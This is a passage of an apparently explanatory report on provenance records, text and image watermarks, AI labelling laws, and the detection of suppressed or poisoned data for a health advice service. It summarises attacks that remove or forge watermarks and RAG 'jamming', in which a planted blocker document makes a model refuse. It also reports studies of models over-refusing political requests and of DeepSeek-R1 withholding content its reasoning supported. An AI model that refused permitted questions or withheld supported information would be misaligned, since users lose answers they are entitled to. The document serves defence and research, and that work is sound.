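C2PA maintains that list through a conformance programme, and C2PA (2025) describes a second list for the authorities that sign timestamps. If the parent had used an app that ignores the standard, the hash would no longer match or the record would be gone. As a partial remedy, the website imgkey describes a watermark or visual fingerprint that links the picture to its record and survives moderate changes to the file.

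A valid record shows that a particular signer made certain statements about this exact file. Under the trust model in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, whether to believe those statements depends on who signed them. Even an honest signer's record can mislead. For example, if someone photographs a fake image of a rash displayed on a laptop screen, the phone will correctly record that its camera took the picture.

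Signing devices can also have faults. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6 III camera after a photographer got the camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken. The revocation cast doubt on genuine photos signed with those certificates.

### Counting favoured words

A file can lose its metadata, so some AI companies also hide a watermark in the content itself. Google's version is SynthID. For images, one neural network slightly changes the pixels, and another checks pictures for the resulting pattern.

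A watermark in text has to affect the choice of words, because there are no pixels to adjust. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describe a simple way to do this in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. At each step, a secret key and the preceding token determine which part of the vocabulary is favoured, and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose from that part. A reader doesn't notice, but a detector with the key can recreate each selection and count the favoured tokens.

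Suppose half the vocabulary is favoured at each step. In unmarked text of *n* tokens, the count behaves roughly like the number of heads in *n* coin tosses:

expected count = *n* / 2

standard deviation = √(*n* × ½ × ½) = √*n* / 2

For an answer of 200 tokens, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.07. If the detector counts 136 favoured tokens, the score is

(136 − 100) / 7.07 = 5.1

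Unmarked text would score that high less than one time in a million. If somebody rewrites the second half of the answer, the first 100 tokens still contain about 68 favoured ones, but the new 100 contain only about 50. The total of 118 gives a score of 2.5, which unmarked text reaches about 0.6% of the time. A detector with a threshold of 2.5 would wrongly flag about 6,000 of every million unmarked documents. Raising the threshold to 4 would reduce that to about 30, but the detector would miss the half-rewritten answer.

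The score also depends on length. With the same share of favoured tokens, a 50-token answer would score half as high as the 200-token one. Dosing instructions are especially hard to mark because they leave the model little choice of words.

SynthID's text version replaces the favoured list with a tournament. The model draws several candidates for the next token and picks the winner using random-looking scores calculated from a secret key. The detector recalculates the scores of the chosen tokens and tests whether their average is higher than unmarked text would give. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, tried this on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality in users' feedback. The question of quality came up again when Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI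 Act Newsletter #109*, reports that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

### Lost, removed and forged marks

Platforms often drop metadata when they re-encode an upload. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to find out. One video is too few to estimate a failure rate, but the test shows that a record attached to an upload can fail to reach viewers.

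Watermarks survive re-encoding better, but people can remove them on purpose. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports removing 93% to 99% of the marks made by one method that had resisted earlier attacks. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner attacked a range of image watermarks, and afterward none was detected more than 43% of the time.

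Watermarks can also be forged, which makes genuine material look artificial. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) forged and removed several text watermarks for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2025) showed that some image watermarks can be forged onto real photographs. In the dispute over a wrong dose, a dishonest manager could add an AI watermark to the patient's genuine recording and then pretend to discover it.

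How much to rely on a mark therefore depends on whether anyone has a reason to fake or remove it. Most people who post generated pictures have no such reason, so the engineers who want to remove these pictures from 50,000 training photos can usefully discard the marked ones. In a dispute over a single recording, somebody may well have a reason, so the service should look for the original.

### Marking rules and the delayed duty on data poisoning

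Since August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to ensure that the output of their AI generators is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave generators already on the market four more months, until 2 December. It also delayed by more than a year the Act's duty to guard against data poisoning.

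| Rule | Who has to comply | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI that generates audio, images, video or text | Mark the output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| EU, Article 50(4) | Organisations and professionals who use such AI | Visibly or audibly label deepfakes, and label some text on public matters | 2 August 2026 |
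| EU, Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Protect the system against data poisoning and other attacks | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |
| China, labelling measures of 2025 | AI services and platforms | Add visible labels and metadata; check uploads for them | 1 September 2025 |
| California, AI Transparency Act as amended in 2025 | Large AI services, then large platforms and camera makers | Hidden marks and a free detection tool; platforms show provenance | 2 August 2026; platforms 2027; cameras 2028 |

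According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Act doesn't cover someone who makes a deepfake for personal, non-professional use. AI-written text about public health needs no label if somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it and either a knowledgeable person has reviewed its substance or an editor controls its content. A hidden watermark doesn't satisfy the labelling duty for deepfakes, because people must be able to recognise the label without special tools. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

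In the EU, a public authority that puts an AI system into service under its own name is also a provider, so the health service would have to mark its own answers. It could use marking that the model's supplier had built in. The marks would also let the engineers recognise the service's old answers if the crawler later collected copies.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). Signatories agree to use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark for most media. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text is exempt. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories for marking.

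The code will also make marks easier to check. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that signatories must provide free detection and, by 2 February 2027, a shared way to find the right detector for a file. Until then, a fact-checker may have to try each company's tool in turn. Companies may restrict detection for text to verified experts, so the health service might have to apply for access. IPTC also points out that no current marking technique is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable all at once, as the Act requires.

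The duty on data poisoning is in Article 15(5), which applies only to high-risk systems. A system for emergency patient triage is high-risk, but a general advice service may not be. The European Commission's *Article 15* calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. It also covers poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err, which might include a planted page in a search index. It doesn't mention withheld data. If the service is high-risk and starts before the duty applies, it may have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly in the meantime. The engineers shouldn't wait for the deadline, because parents would be exposed to the wrong dosing interval until then.

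China's rules give platforms a larger role. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) require them to check uploads for hidden labels and to warn users about confirmed or suspected AI content. They also forbid anyone from maliciously removing, altering or forging labels. The United States regulates marking mainly through state laws. California's Act covers images, video and audio, but not text, from services with more than 1 million monthly users. From January 2027 it also forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. The European code's rule against removing marks is narrower. It covers only files that signatories' AI systems take in and transform, so it may not apply when a social network re-encodes a video. The US agencies' May 2025 guidance on data poisoning remains advice.

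These laws won't make whoever wrote the painkiller articles cooperate, because that person can write the text by hand or use a generator that adds no mark. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, similarly argues that the European rules improve transparency but can't by themselves deal with wider threats such as foreign interference.

### Does a missing record make a photo suspicious?

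Unlike detectors, origin records don't depend on how realistic fakes are. Even a perfect fake of a hospital scan won't have the hospital's signature unless the attacker has the hospital's key. This is a strong argument for signatures but a much weaker one for watermarks, which researchers keep finding ways to remove and forge.

Critics reply that few genuine files have a signed record, so people may start to distrust the rest. A missing record is weak evidence that a photo is fake, as an invented example shows. Suppose users send the service 10,000 photos, of which 20 are fakes without records, and 10% of the genuine photos have valid records. Fakes make up 0.20% of all the photos and 0.22% of those without records. Even if 95% of the genuine photos had records, 519 photos would lack one, including the 20 fakes. If the service treated all 519 as fake, it would be wrong about 96% of them.

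The same arithmetic supports using provenance records where nearly every genuine file has one. If a hospital signs all its scans, an unsigned scan attributed to it is suspicious enough to justify calling the hospital to check. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether rules that suit hospitals and news agencies should also apply to the public, and the critics are right that they shouldn't.

Anonymity is another reason to treat the public differently. A nurse who films unsafe conditions on a ward may want people to believe the film without knowing who made it, but a record of the time, place and device could identify her. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, asked that the European code limit personal data in these records to what is strictly necessary or what the user has chosen to include. It also wanted signatories to be able to remove personal data on request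 while keeping the rest of the record.

The final code partly does this by encouraging signatories to add more detail but leave out private information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. The law firm PLMJ lists the optional details as the AI system, its provider, the time, the model version and the type of operation, none of which names the user. This protects people who use AI tools better than it protects the nurse, whose camera and editing app may record other things. A camera maker can vouch for a picture without naming the camera's owner, but the owner has to trust the maker not to link them to the picture.

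More labels won't necessarily help users. PPC Land reports that Meta signed the code but warned that a growing number of labels could overwhelm people. Meta has an interest in lighter rules, but its concern is reasonable for a health service, where a caller worried about a child needs the correct dose more than a detailed technical history. The service can keep the full record for staff and show users only the source and date.

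### What to require of each source

The service can demand most from suppliers it has contracts with and least from the public.

| Source | What the service should require | If the record is missing or doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled websites | Address, owner if known, date and both hashes, saved by the crawler | Leave the page out of training on doses and emergencies |
| Bought or shared datasets | A signed list of hashes, a version number and an account of how the data was collected | Reject files that don't match; ask for a new copy |
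| The company that supplied the pre-trained model | A signed hash of the weights, and a description of the training data and tests for poisoning | Test the model more heavily, or choose another supplier |
| Pages in the search index | Owner, date and hash of every version | Keep using the last approved version until someone reviews the change |
| Government health data | A signed file if the agency offers one, otherwise a dated copy from its official site | Confirm the figures with the agency |
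| Hospitals' scans and letters | A signature, or delivery through an agreed channel | Ask the hospital for its own copy |
| Users' photos and recordings | Nothing, but check any record that comes with them | Treat them like any other unsigned file |

A contract should also require the supplier to report a stolen signing key and any later correction to its data. Otherwise the service could keep accepting an attacker's files because their signatures are valid, or keep training on a page that its publisher has withdrawn as wrong.

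## Finding data that has been suppressed

Provenance records describe the files that a service receives. If a ministry deletes a page before the health service's crawler first visits it, the service has no record of the page, and every document that does arrive may pass every check. To find suppressed data, the engineers need some idea of what should have arrived.

### Six ways to keep true data out

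People can suppress data at its source, on its way to the service, or after it has entered the index.

| Method | Who can use it | What the health service notices | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion or censorship at the source | A publisher, platform or government | Fewer documents on one subject, or nothing unusual | Compare with other languages and archives |
| Network shutdown | A government or network operator | Many sites in one region stop responding together | Count responding sites by region |
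| Removal or pausing of official data | The agency that publishes it, or its superiors | A missing page, or a page that never changes | Send an alert when new figures are overdue |
| Abusive takedown request | Anyone willing to make a false legal claim | One page disappears from a website or search engine | Ask the page's author |
| Drowning out | Anyone who can publish in bulk | Many more documents on a subject, most with the same message | Count independent owners instead of documents |
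| Jamming | Anyone who can get a document into the index | The model declines a question it used to answer | Remove the retrieved passages one at a time and ask again |

A network shutdown is the easiest of these to notice, but the gap in the data can remain after the connection returns. Suppose a government cuts off a region for ten days during an outbreak. Local clinics may resume their daily reports afterwards without posting the ten they missed. Software that treats a missing report as zero cases will then show an outbreak that stopped and restarted.

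In an abusive takedown, someone makes a false copyright or defamation claim so that a web host or search engine removes an accurate page. The author may get the page restored, but any training set collected in the meantime will lack it.

Drowning out pushes true pages down the search results without removing them. Readers and search software look at only a few results, so moving a true page from third place to thirtieth has almost the same effect as deleting it. An attacker needs far fewer pages to do this in a data void, where little has been published on the topic.

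### Official figures that stopped without notice

There are real cases similar to the withdrawn measles table. In January 2025, White House officials told US health agencies to pause external communications and take down pages "promoting gender ideology" within 48 hours. By early February, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and other agencies had removed pages on subjects including HIV, tuberculosis and teenage depression, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *46% of CDC surveillance databases paused in 2025*.

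Other CDC data stayed online but was no longer updated. Jeremy Jacobs of Vanderbilt University and colleagues examined 1,359 records in the agency's public catalogue on 28 October 2025 and found 82 databases that the agency had previously updated at least monthly. They counted a database as overdue if it was more than 30 days past its scheduled update. The HIV magazine POZ reports that 38 of the 82 (46%) were overdue without explanation, and that 34 of those had no entries from the previous six months. Vaccines were the subject of 33 of the 38 overdue databases. When the researchers looked again on 2 December, only one of the 38 had resumed updates.

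The 38 databases remained publicly accessible with no notice that they were out of date, according to AJMC (2026). A crawler that checks only whether a page loads would have reported all of them as working.

These pauses may not be suppression, which has to be deliberate. AJMC lists policy shifts, staff losses and budget constraints as contributing factors. Random neglect is unlikely because the pauses are concentrated in vaccine data, but the loss of one team could produce the same pattern. The health service needs another source for the figures either way, so its engineers can start looking for one before anyone establishes whether the pauses were deliberate.

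### One document that stops an answer

An attacker who can't delete a page from the service's index may still be able to stop the model from using it. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call this jamming in *Machine Against the RAG*. The attacker adds a single "blocker" document, which the search retrieves along with the genuine passages. The model then declines to answer, typically on the grounds that it lacks information or that an answer would be unsafe. In their tests, the search retrieved the blocker for more than 97% of the targeted questions and never for unrelated ones.

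Jamming can work even when most of the passages the model receives are genuine, whereas the PoisonedRAG attack filled most of the top five places with false ones. Jamming is also harder to catch. A pharmacist can check a wrong dose against the product information, but a refusal contains no fact to check, and models often decline for good reasons. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher safety scores tended to be more vulnerable, because the attack exploits their tendency to refuse. A health service that chooses the most cautious model may therefore get one that is easier to jam.

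The attack has demanding requirements. Shafran and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the exact wording of the question and can repeatedly query the system and edit the planted document. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) points out that this repeated querying and editing increases the risk of detection and tends to produce a document that works against only one model. It presents a newer form of the attack meant to transfer between models, so the service shouldn't rely on these obstacles lasting.

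If the service already tracks refusals by subject, its engineers can investigate a sudden rise. If a refused question retrieves five passages, they can ask it five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. If the model answers only when one particular passage is absent, somebody should read that passage. This test fails if the attacker has planted two passages that block the answer, since removing either one leaves the other in place. The engineers would then have to leave out two passages at a time, which takes ten more attempts.

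### Models that withhold and websites that block crawlers

A model may also decline to answer because its developer trained it to. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested this with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had censored. For 12 topics it returned an error or nothing. For another 72, or 11% of the total, its reasoning mentioned the topic's keywords but its answer contained none of them. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China.

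The keyword test is weak evidence of what information the model had, because the reasoning may have repeated words from the prompt. In a more informative test, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and had it write the answer. V3's answers often used words such as "transparency", "government" and "data" where R1's did not. The two models may differ in style, but the result suggests that R1 tended to leave out material that its reasoning supported.

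A model may have learned to avoid a subject, which isn't data suppression in the sense used here. Adding the missing documents to an index may not help in that case, and the service would have to retrain the model or choose another one.

Western models also withhold some political material. In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, ran tests from Australia on ten commercial models, asking for material such as protest flyers and satirical limericks. *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and none of the five against Donald Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no political requests.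 *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the refusal rate for China was 45% and that the Board couldn't determine the causes but suggested a mixture of training data, later safety training and company policy. A refusal alone is therefore poor evidence that somebody has tampered with the data.

Website owners who block AI crawlers also keep true data from models. Zhang and colleagues cite figures that more than a million customers of the web infrastructure company Cloudflare had chosen to block them by July 2025. They also cite a finding that more than 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a large public training set, became fully closed to crawlers between 2023 and 2024.

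Read literally, the definition of data suppression includes these owners, since they deliberately withhold true data from models. But most of them are controlling the use of their own work, which people can still read, and the service can ask for a licence. The distinction isn't always clear, because a ministry could use the same setting to keep outbreak figures out of AI services. The engineers should respect a block and record it as the reason a page is missing, so that nobody later mistakes it for a deletion. They should still count the missing page as a gap, because the model lacks it whatever the owner's motive.

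### Six hundred true posts and a false impression

Suppose patients write 1,000 genuine posts about a hospital, half of them critical, and the hospital gets the platform to delete 80% of the critical ones. That leaves 100 critical posts among 600, or 17%. Somebody who asks the health service's model what patients think of the hospital may be told that most are satisfied.

None of the 600 posts is false, so a poison filter has nothing to catch. Hashes match, signatures are valid, and the authors are real people who would confirm what they wrote. The fault is in the proportions:

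share left = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Here *p* is the original share of critical posts and *d* is the fraction of them that somebody deleted. One equation can't determine two unknowns, so the engineers can't calculate *p* or *d* from the 17% alone. All three of these invented histories leave the same 600 posts.

| Posts written | Critical posts written | Critical posts deleted | Posts left |
|---|---|---|---|
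| 600 | 100 | None | 100 critical, 500 others |
| 1,000 | 500 | 400 (80%) | 100 critical, 500 others |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 100 critical, 500 others |

To choose between these histories, the engineers need information from outside the 600 posts, such as an earlier count, another archive or the platform's own deletion records.

Reaching 17% by adding favourable posts instead would take 2,000 of them on top of the original 1,000. That is five times as many posts as the hospital deleted, and a filter or a person could notice each added post. Anyone who searched for the 500 critical posts could also still find them.

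### State-written text in training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the largest study of how governments influence training data, and it mainly measures this kind of flooding. The paper reports six linked studies, which began with two collections of Chinese text: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology.

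The first study searched for this material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training set drawn from Common Crawl. It counted a document as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with a state article that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third text. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. For documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the copied text in place.

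The second study looked for signs that commercial models had trained on such text. The researchers gave five models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

In the third study, an experiment, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar subjects, or on general Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction.

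This experiment provides the best evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed the training data and measured the effect. It probably overstates how much the same 6,400 articles would affect a commercial model. The researchers trained Llama on them one after another, late in its training, whereas a developer would normally scatter them through billions of other documents. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

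In the fourth study, the researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers, which were translated into one language to hide the language of the prompt. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The fifth study found a similar difference with questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Chinese Communist Party.

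The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Four models answered questions about each country's politics in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. Good Authority later published a similar result for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries, so the pattern isn't limited to older models.

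The 37-country result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. People there may write favourably about their leaders out of fear or conviction, without any script. The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The pattern held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison, and it appeared only for questions about the country itself. They say that no single study is decisive but that state influence on training data best explains all six together. That seems right for China, where the first three studies trace the text itself, but less certain for the other countries.

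None of the six studies counts missing documents. The 1.64% is text that the state added or approved, and the experiment tests how more of it affects a model. Censorship could contribute to the differences between languages in the last three studies, but flooding alone might also produce them.

Waight and colleagues also note that state-owned news outlets often make their articles free to read, while independent publishers have lost income and some are suing to keep their work out of training sets. If independent outlets block crawlers and state outlets don't, the state's share of the training data rises even if nobody publishes anything new or deletes anything. The equivalent in the hospital example would be 400 critical patients moving their posts to a private forum.

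### What deletion does to a model

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) is a better starting point for evidence about deletion. It compares Baidu Baike, which reviews every edit before publication, with Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. Baike had no page on the "June 4th Incident", the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square, or on the activist Chen Guangcheng. When the researchers tried to create pages on subjects like these, they got an error message.

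They then examined word embeddings from each encyclopedia, which are vectors that represent each word based on the words that appear near it. For example, they measured whether "democracy" was closer to words like "stability" or "chaos". In Baike's vectors, freedom, democracy and collective action generally had more negative associations than in Wikipedia's, and the Communist Party had more positive ones, although some differences were small enough to be due to chance.

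Analyzing the tone of an encyclopedia can reveal hostile articles about dissidents, but detecting missing articles requires a count. Yang and Roberts expected Baike to associate dissidents with negative words, but found the opposite on one of their two measures. They suspected that Baike contained too little about these people to give their names any clear associations. To check, they counted the pages that linked to each of 18 people whom the Party denounces. Wikipedia had more links for two thirds of them, even though Baike was 16 times larger.

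Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the difference. Yang and Roberts used each set of vectors to train programs that label news headlines as positive or negative. One type of program was right 76.8% of the time with Baike's vectors and 76.3% with Wikipedia's. But the two versions made different mistakes. With Baike's vectors, the program labelled a headline about the Taiwanese president hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as negative, while people and the Wikipedia version labelled it positive.

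Baike and Wikipedia differ in more than censorship. They have different editors, rules and readers, and some people avoid sensitive subjects without anyone deleting their work. Yang and Roberts say they can't separate the effect of censorship from these other differences.

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, removed one confounder by using only Chinese. They gave seven Western models the same requests, with identical wording and grammar, in the Simplified characters used in mainland China and the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Each request was "Tell me about" followed by one of 1,147 sensitive subjects, such as a censored keyword or the name of a political prisoner, or by one of 491 ordinary nouns used as controls.

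Some answers differed sharply between the two scripts. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described their language, farming and festivals, and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked in Traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide. Across the sensitive topics, six of the seven models wrote more positively about pro-government subjects in Simplified than in Traditional.

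The statistical case is less clear than this example suggests. Ahmed and colleagues compared the scripts on four measures: refusals, how opinionated the answers were, how closely the answers resembled censored text, and word associations. They did this for prompts in Chinese and for English prompts that requested an answer in each script, for a total of 56 comparisons across the seven models. By their criteria, 32 of the 56 showed censorship bias, including at least three for every model. But the scripts also differed significantly in 18 of the 56 comparisons for the ordinary nouns, which are not censored and served as the control. The control had fewer than half as many subjects, so a difference of the same size was less likely to reach significance there, and 18 may understate how often the scripts differ for reasons other than censorship.

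Refusals account for 12 of the 32. The researchers counted a difference in either direction as possible evidence, but the models refused Chinese prompts more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850 times). If censored training data made models reluctant to discuss a subject, one would expect more refusals in Simplified. Without refusals, the totals are 20 of 42 for the sensitive subjects and 15 of 42 for the nouns.

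The study is therefore good evidence that the choice of script changes what a user learns, but weaker evidence that censorship is the reason. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that cultural differences and the amount of text in each script could contribute, and that they know little about how developers trained these models. Flooding could also be a cause, because state-written news in Simplified characters would shift the answers in the same direction as deleting criticism would.

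### Four checks for missing documents

The health service's engineers can look for gaps directly, because they control their own crawler and index.

Engineers can start by recording how many documents to expect from each source. Suppose a regional health agency normally publishes 12 pages a week, and one week only 3 arrive. If pages appeared independently at a steady rate, a week with 3 or fewer would happen about 0.2% of the time. A service that watches 500 such agencies and sends an alert for every such week would get about one false alarm a week by chance, and more during holidays. Engineers can reduce the false alarms by comparing each week with the same week in earlier years.

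Engineers should also count old documents again. If a crawler found 310 pages from March when it ran in April, and finds only 240 of them in August, somebody has removed or moved the other 70. Web pages disappear for many innocent reasons, so the engineers should compare the losses across subjects. A loss of 5% on most subjects and 40% on one vaccine would need an explanation.

The second check compares coverage across languages or archives, much as Yang and Roberts compared links. Suppose the service has about four English documents for every Spanish one on most drugs, but forty for every Spanish one on one drug. A doctor might know of an innocent reason, such as the drug not being sold in Spanish-speaking countries. If nobody knows of one, the engineers should look for missing Spanish pages.

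Censorship can also damage the uncensored source used for comparison. Yang and Roberts cite an estimate that China's 2015 block of Chinese-language Wikipedia reduced its page views by about 3 million a day. After a block in 2005, even editors outside the mainland contributed less because they had fewer readers. The encyclopedia is therefore smaller than it would have been, so a comparison with it will miss some of what censorship removed.

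A third check looks for feeds that have stopped updating. The CDC study's rule, which allows 30 days beyond the stated update schedule, is easy to automate but too slow for weekly measles counts. For those, the service could send an alert after two missed updates. The software should check the newest date in the data rather than the page's modification date, which can change when an agency redesigns the page without adding data.

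The fourth check protects the service's own records. An append-only log is a list that people can extend but can't secretly shorten or rewrite. Each new entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. If a university library saves the latest hash every day, it can detect when someone replaces the log with a shorter one, even if that person is an insider who controls the service's signing key. Like the signed list, the log can show which document was deleted from the training set, whereas voting methods only limit the effect of the deletion.

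### Estimating what two archives both missed

Engineers can estimate how many documents are missing from both of two archives by using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. A biologist marks some fish, releases them and later catches a second batch. The smaller the share of marked fish in that batch, the larger the estimated population.

Suppose one archive has 800 reports about a vaccine, another has 600, and 400 of the reports are in both. The second archive has half of the first one's reports. If it also has half of all the reports that exist, its 600 imply a total of about 1,200:

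total ≈ 800 × 600 / 400 = 1,200

Together the archives hold 800 + 600 − 400 = 1,000 different reports, so about 200 are in neither.

This calculation assumes that being in one archive doesn't make a report any more or less likely to be in the other. A censor who keeps the same reports out of both archives breaks that assumption. Suppose there were 2,000 reports, and a government had 800 of them deleted before either archive could copy them. The archives would collect from the remaining 1,200 and could still end up with 800 reports in one, 600 in the other and 400 in both. The engineers would estimate that 200 reports were missing when the true number was 1,000.

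The usual measure of uncertainty wouldn't reveal the problem to them. For these counts, the standard formula gives a 95% range of about 1,150 to 1,250, which looks reassuringly narrow. But the formula accounts only for chance in which available reports each archive collected, and the 800 deleted reports were never available.

If both archives favour well-known websites, they share more reports than chance would produce, and the estimate is again too low. If two libraries divide the work to avoid duplication, they share few reports, and the estimate is too high. The estimate also rises if the engineers treat two slightly different copies of one report as separate reports, because they miss some of the overlap.

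The best pair of archives would therefore differ in owner, country and method of collecting material. Making a separate estimate for each subject also helps. If the two archives together hold about 90% of the estimated reports on most vaccines but only 60% on one, the engineers know to check that vaccine first. When the same censor has probably affected both archives, they should treat the estimate as a minimum.

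### Filling a gap without creating a new error

Once the engineers know that something is missing, they have four main remedies.

A mirror, or independently stored copy, is the most direct way to recover suppressed data. If the service or a library copied the measles table before the ministry withdrew it, the engineers can put it back in the index. They should first find out why the ministry withdrew it, because publishers also remove tables that contain mistakes. A mirror can't supply figures that nobody published. After three months it may still be an accurate copy, but a parent asking about the current outbreak needs newer numbers.

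Independent sources can provide figures that have been suppressed. For example, regional laboratories, hospitals and neighbouring countries may all count measles cases. Their counts may not be comparable, because some include suspected cases and others only confirmed ones. Some apparently independent sources may also take their figures from the same ministry, and will have no new data once it stops publishing.

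Reweighting corrects the proportions without recovering the documents. In the hospital example, the engineers could count each of the 100 surviving critical posts five times, which restores the original balance of 500 to 500. To choose that weight, they would need to know that the hospital had removed 80% of the critical posts. If they wrongly believed it was 90%, they would use a weight of ten, and critical posts would appear to make up 67% of the total.

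The surviving posts also have to resemble the deleted ones. If the hospital removed every post about infections after surgery, reweighting cannot recover that subject. Reweighting also magnifies the effect of poisoned data. If 20 of the 100 surviving posts were fakes from a rival hospital, they would count as 100 posts.

The fourth remedy is to tell users about the gap. The American College of Physicians' *Nearly half of CDC surveillance databases have halted updates* summarises a proposal that federal databases should show whether they are current, why any updates have paused, when to expect the next one and what has to happen before updates resume. The health service could apply the same standard to its own answers. If the latest case count is three months old, the model could give its date, add that the ministry has published nothing since, and direct the caller to a local clinic.

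Such notices help only with gaps that the engineers have found, and people will stop reading them if they appear on every answer. An attacker trying to hide an outbreak might even be satisfied if the service says it has no current figures. The notice should still give any safe advice that doesn't depend on the missing data, such as which measles symptoms need urgent care.

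## Responding to an attack on data

Suppose a pharmacist reports that the health advice service is giving parents the wrong interval between doses of the children's painkiller. Closing an intruder's access wouldn't correct the model, and the false articles would still be on the public web, where the crawler could collect them again. If the problem is instead a withdrawn table of measles cases, there may be no copy to restore.

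### Error, drift or attack?

The engineers should first find out whether the fault is in the index or in the model's weights. They can ask the question several times with retrieval switched off. If the model still gives the wrong interval, the fault is in its weights, though the index may be faulty too. If the wrong interval appears only with retrieval switched on, the engineers should read the retrieved passages.

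The next step is to look for a likely cause. With drift, the pages were once correct, but the regulator has since changed the official interval. An honest error often starts on one site and spreads as others copy it. An attack is more likely if a dozen apparently separate sites published the same wrong number in the same week and turn out to have one owner.

Staff should protect users without waiting to establish intent, because a wrong dose is equally dangerous whether it came from an accident or an attack. Intent matters later, because an attacker may have planted pages about other drugs and may try again after the repair.

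### Containing the harm and keeping the evidence

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests ways for an AI provider to contain an incident, including freezing fine-tuning, returning to a saved version of the model known to be safe, and restricting what an agent can do. An organisation that only uses somebody else's model may instead have to disable the affected application and contact the provider. The health service may need to take both kinds of measures, because it fine-tuned a model that another company had pre-trained.

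The quickest measure is a rule that stops the model from answering dosing questions about the painkiller and refers callers to a pharmacist. The engineers can then pause the crawler, fine-tuning and automatic deletions from the index. If they return to an earlier model or index, they should first test it with the same dosing question, because it may be poisoned too. An index from three weeks ago will also lack any drug recalls issued since then, so staff have to check urgent notices and add them by hand.

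Engineers should copy the current model and index before changing anything, because replacing the index may destroy the best record of which pages misled the model. For a compromised agent, *SoK* (2026) recommends preserving conversations, retrieved documents and snapshots of the agent's memory, in addition to the usual steps of revoking credentials and blocking outgoing traffic.

### Tracing a wrong answer

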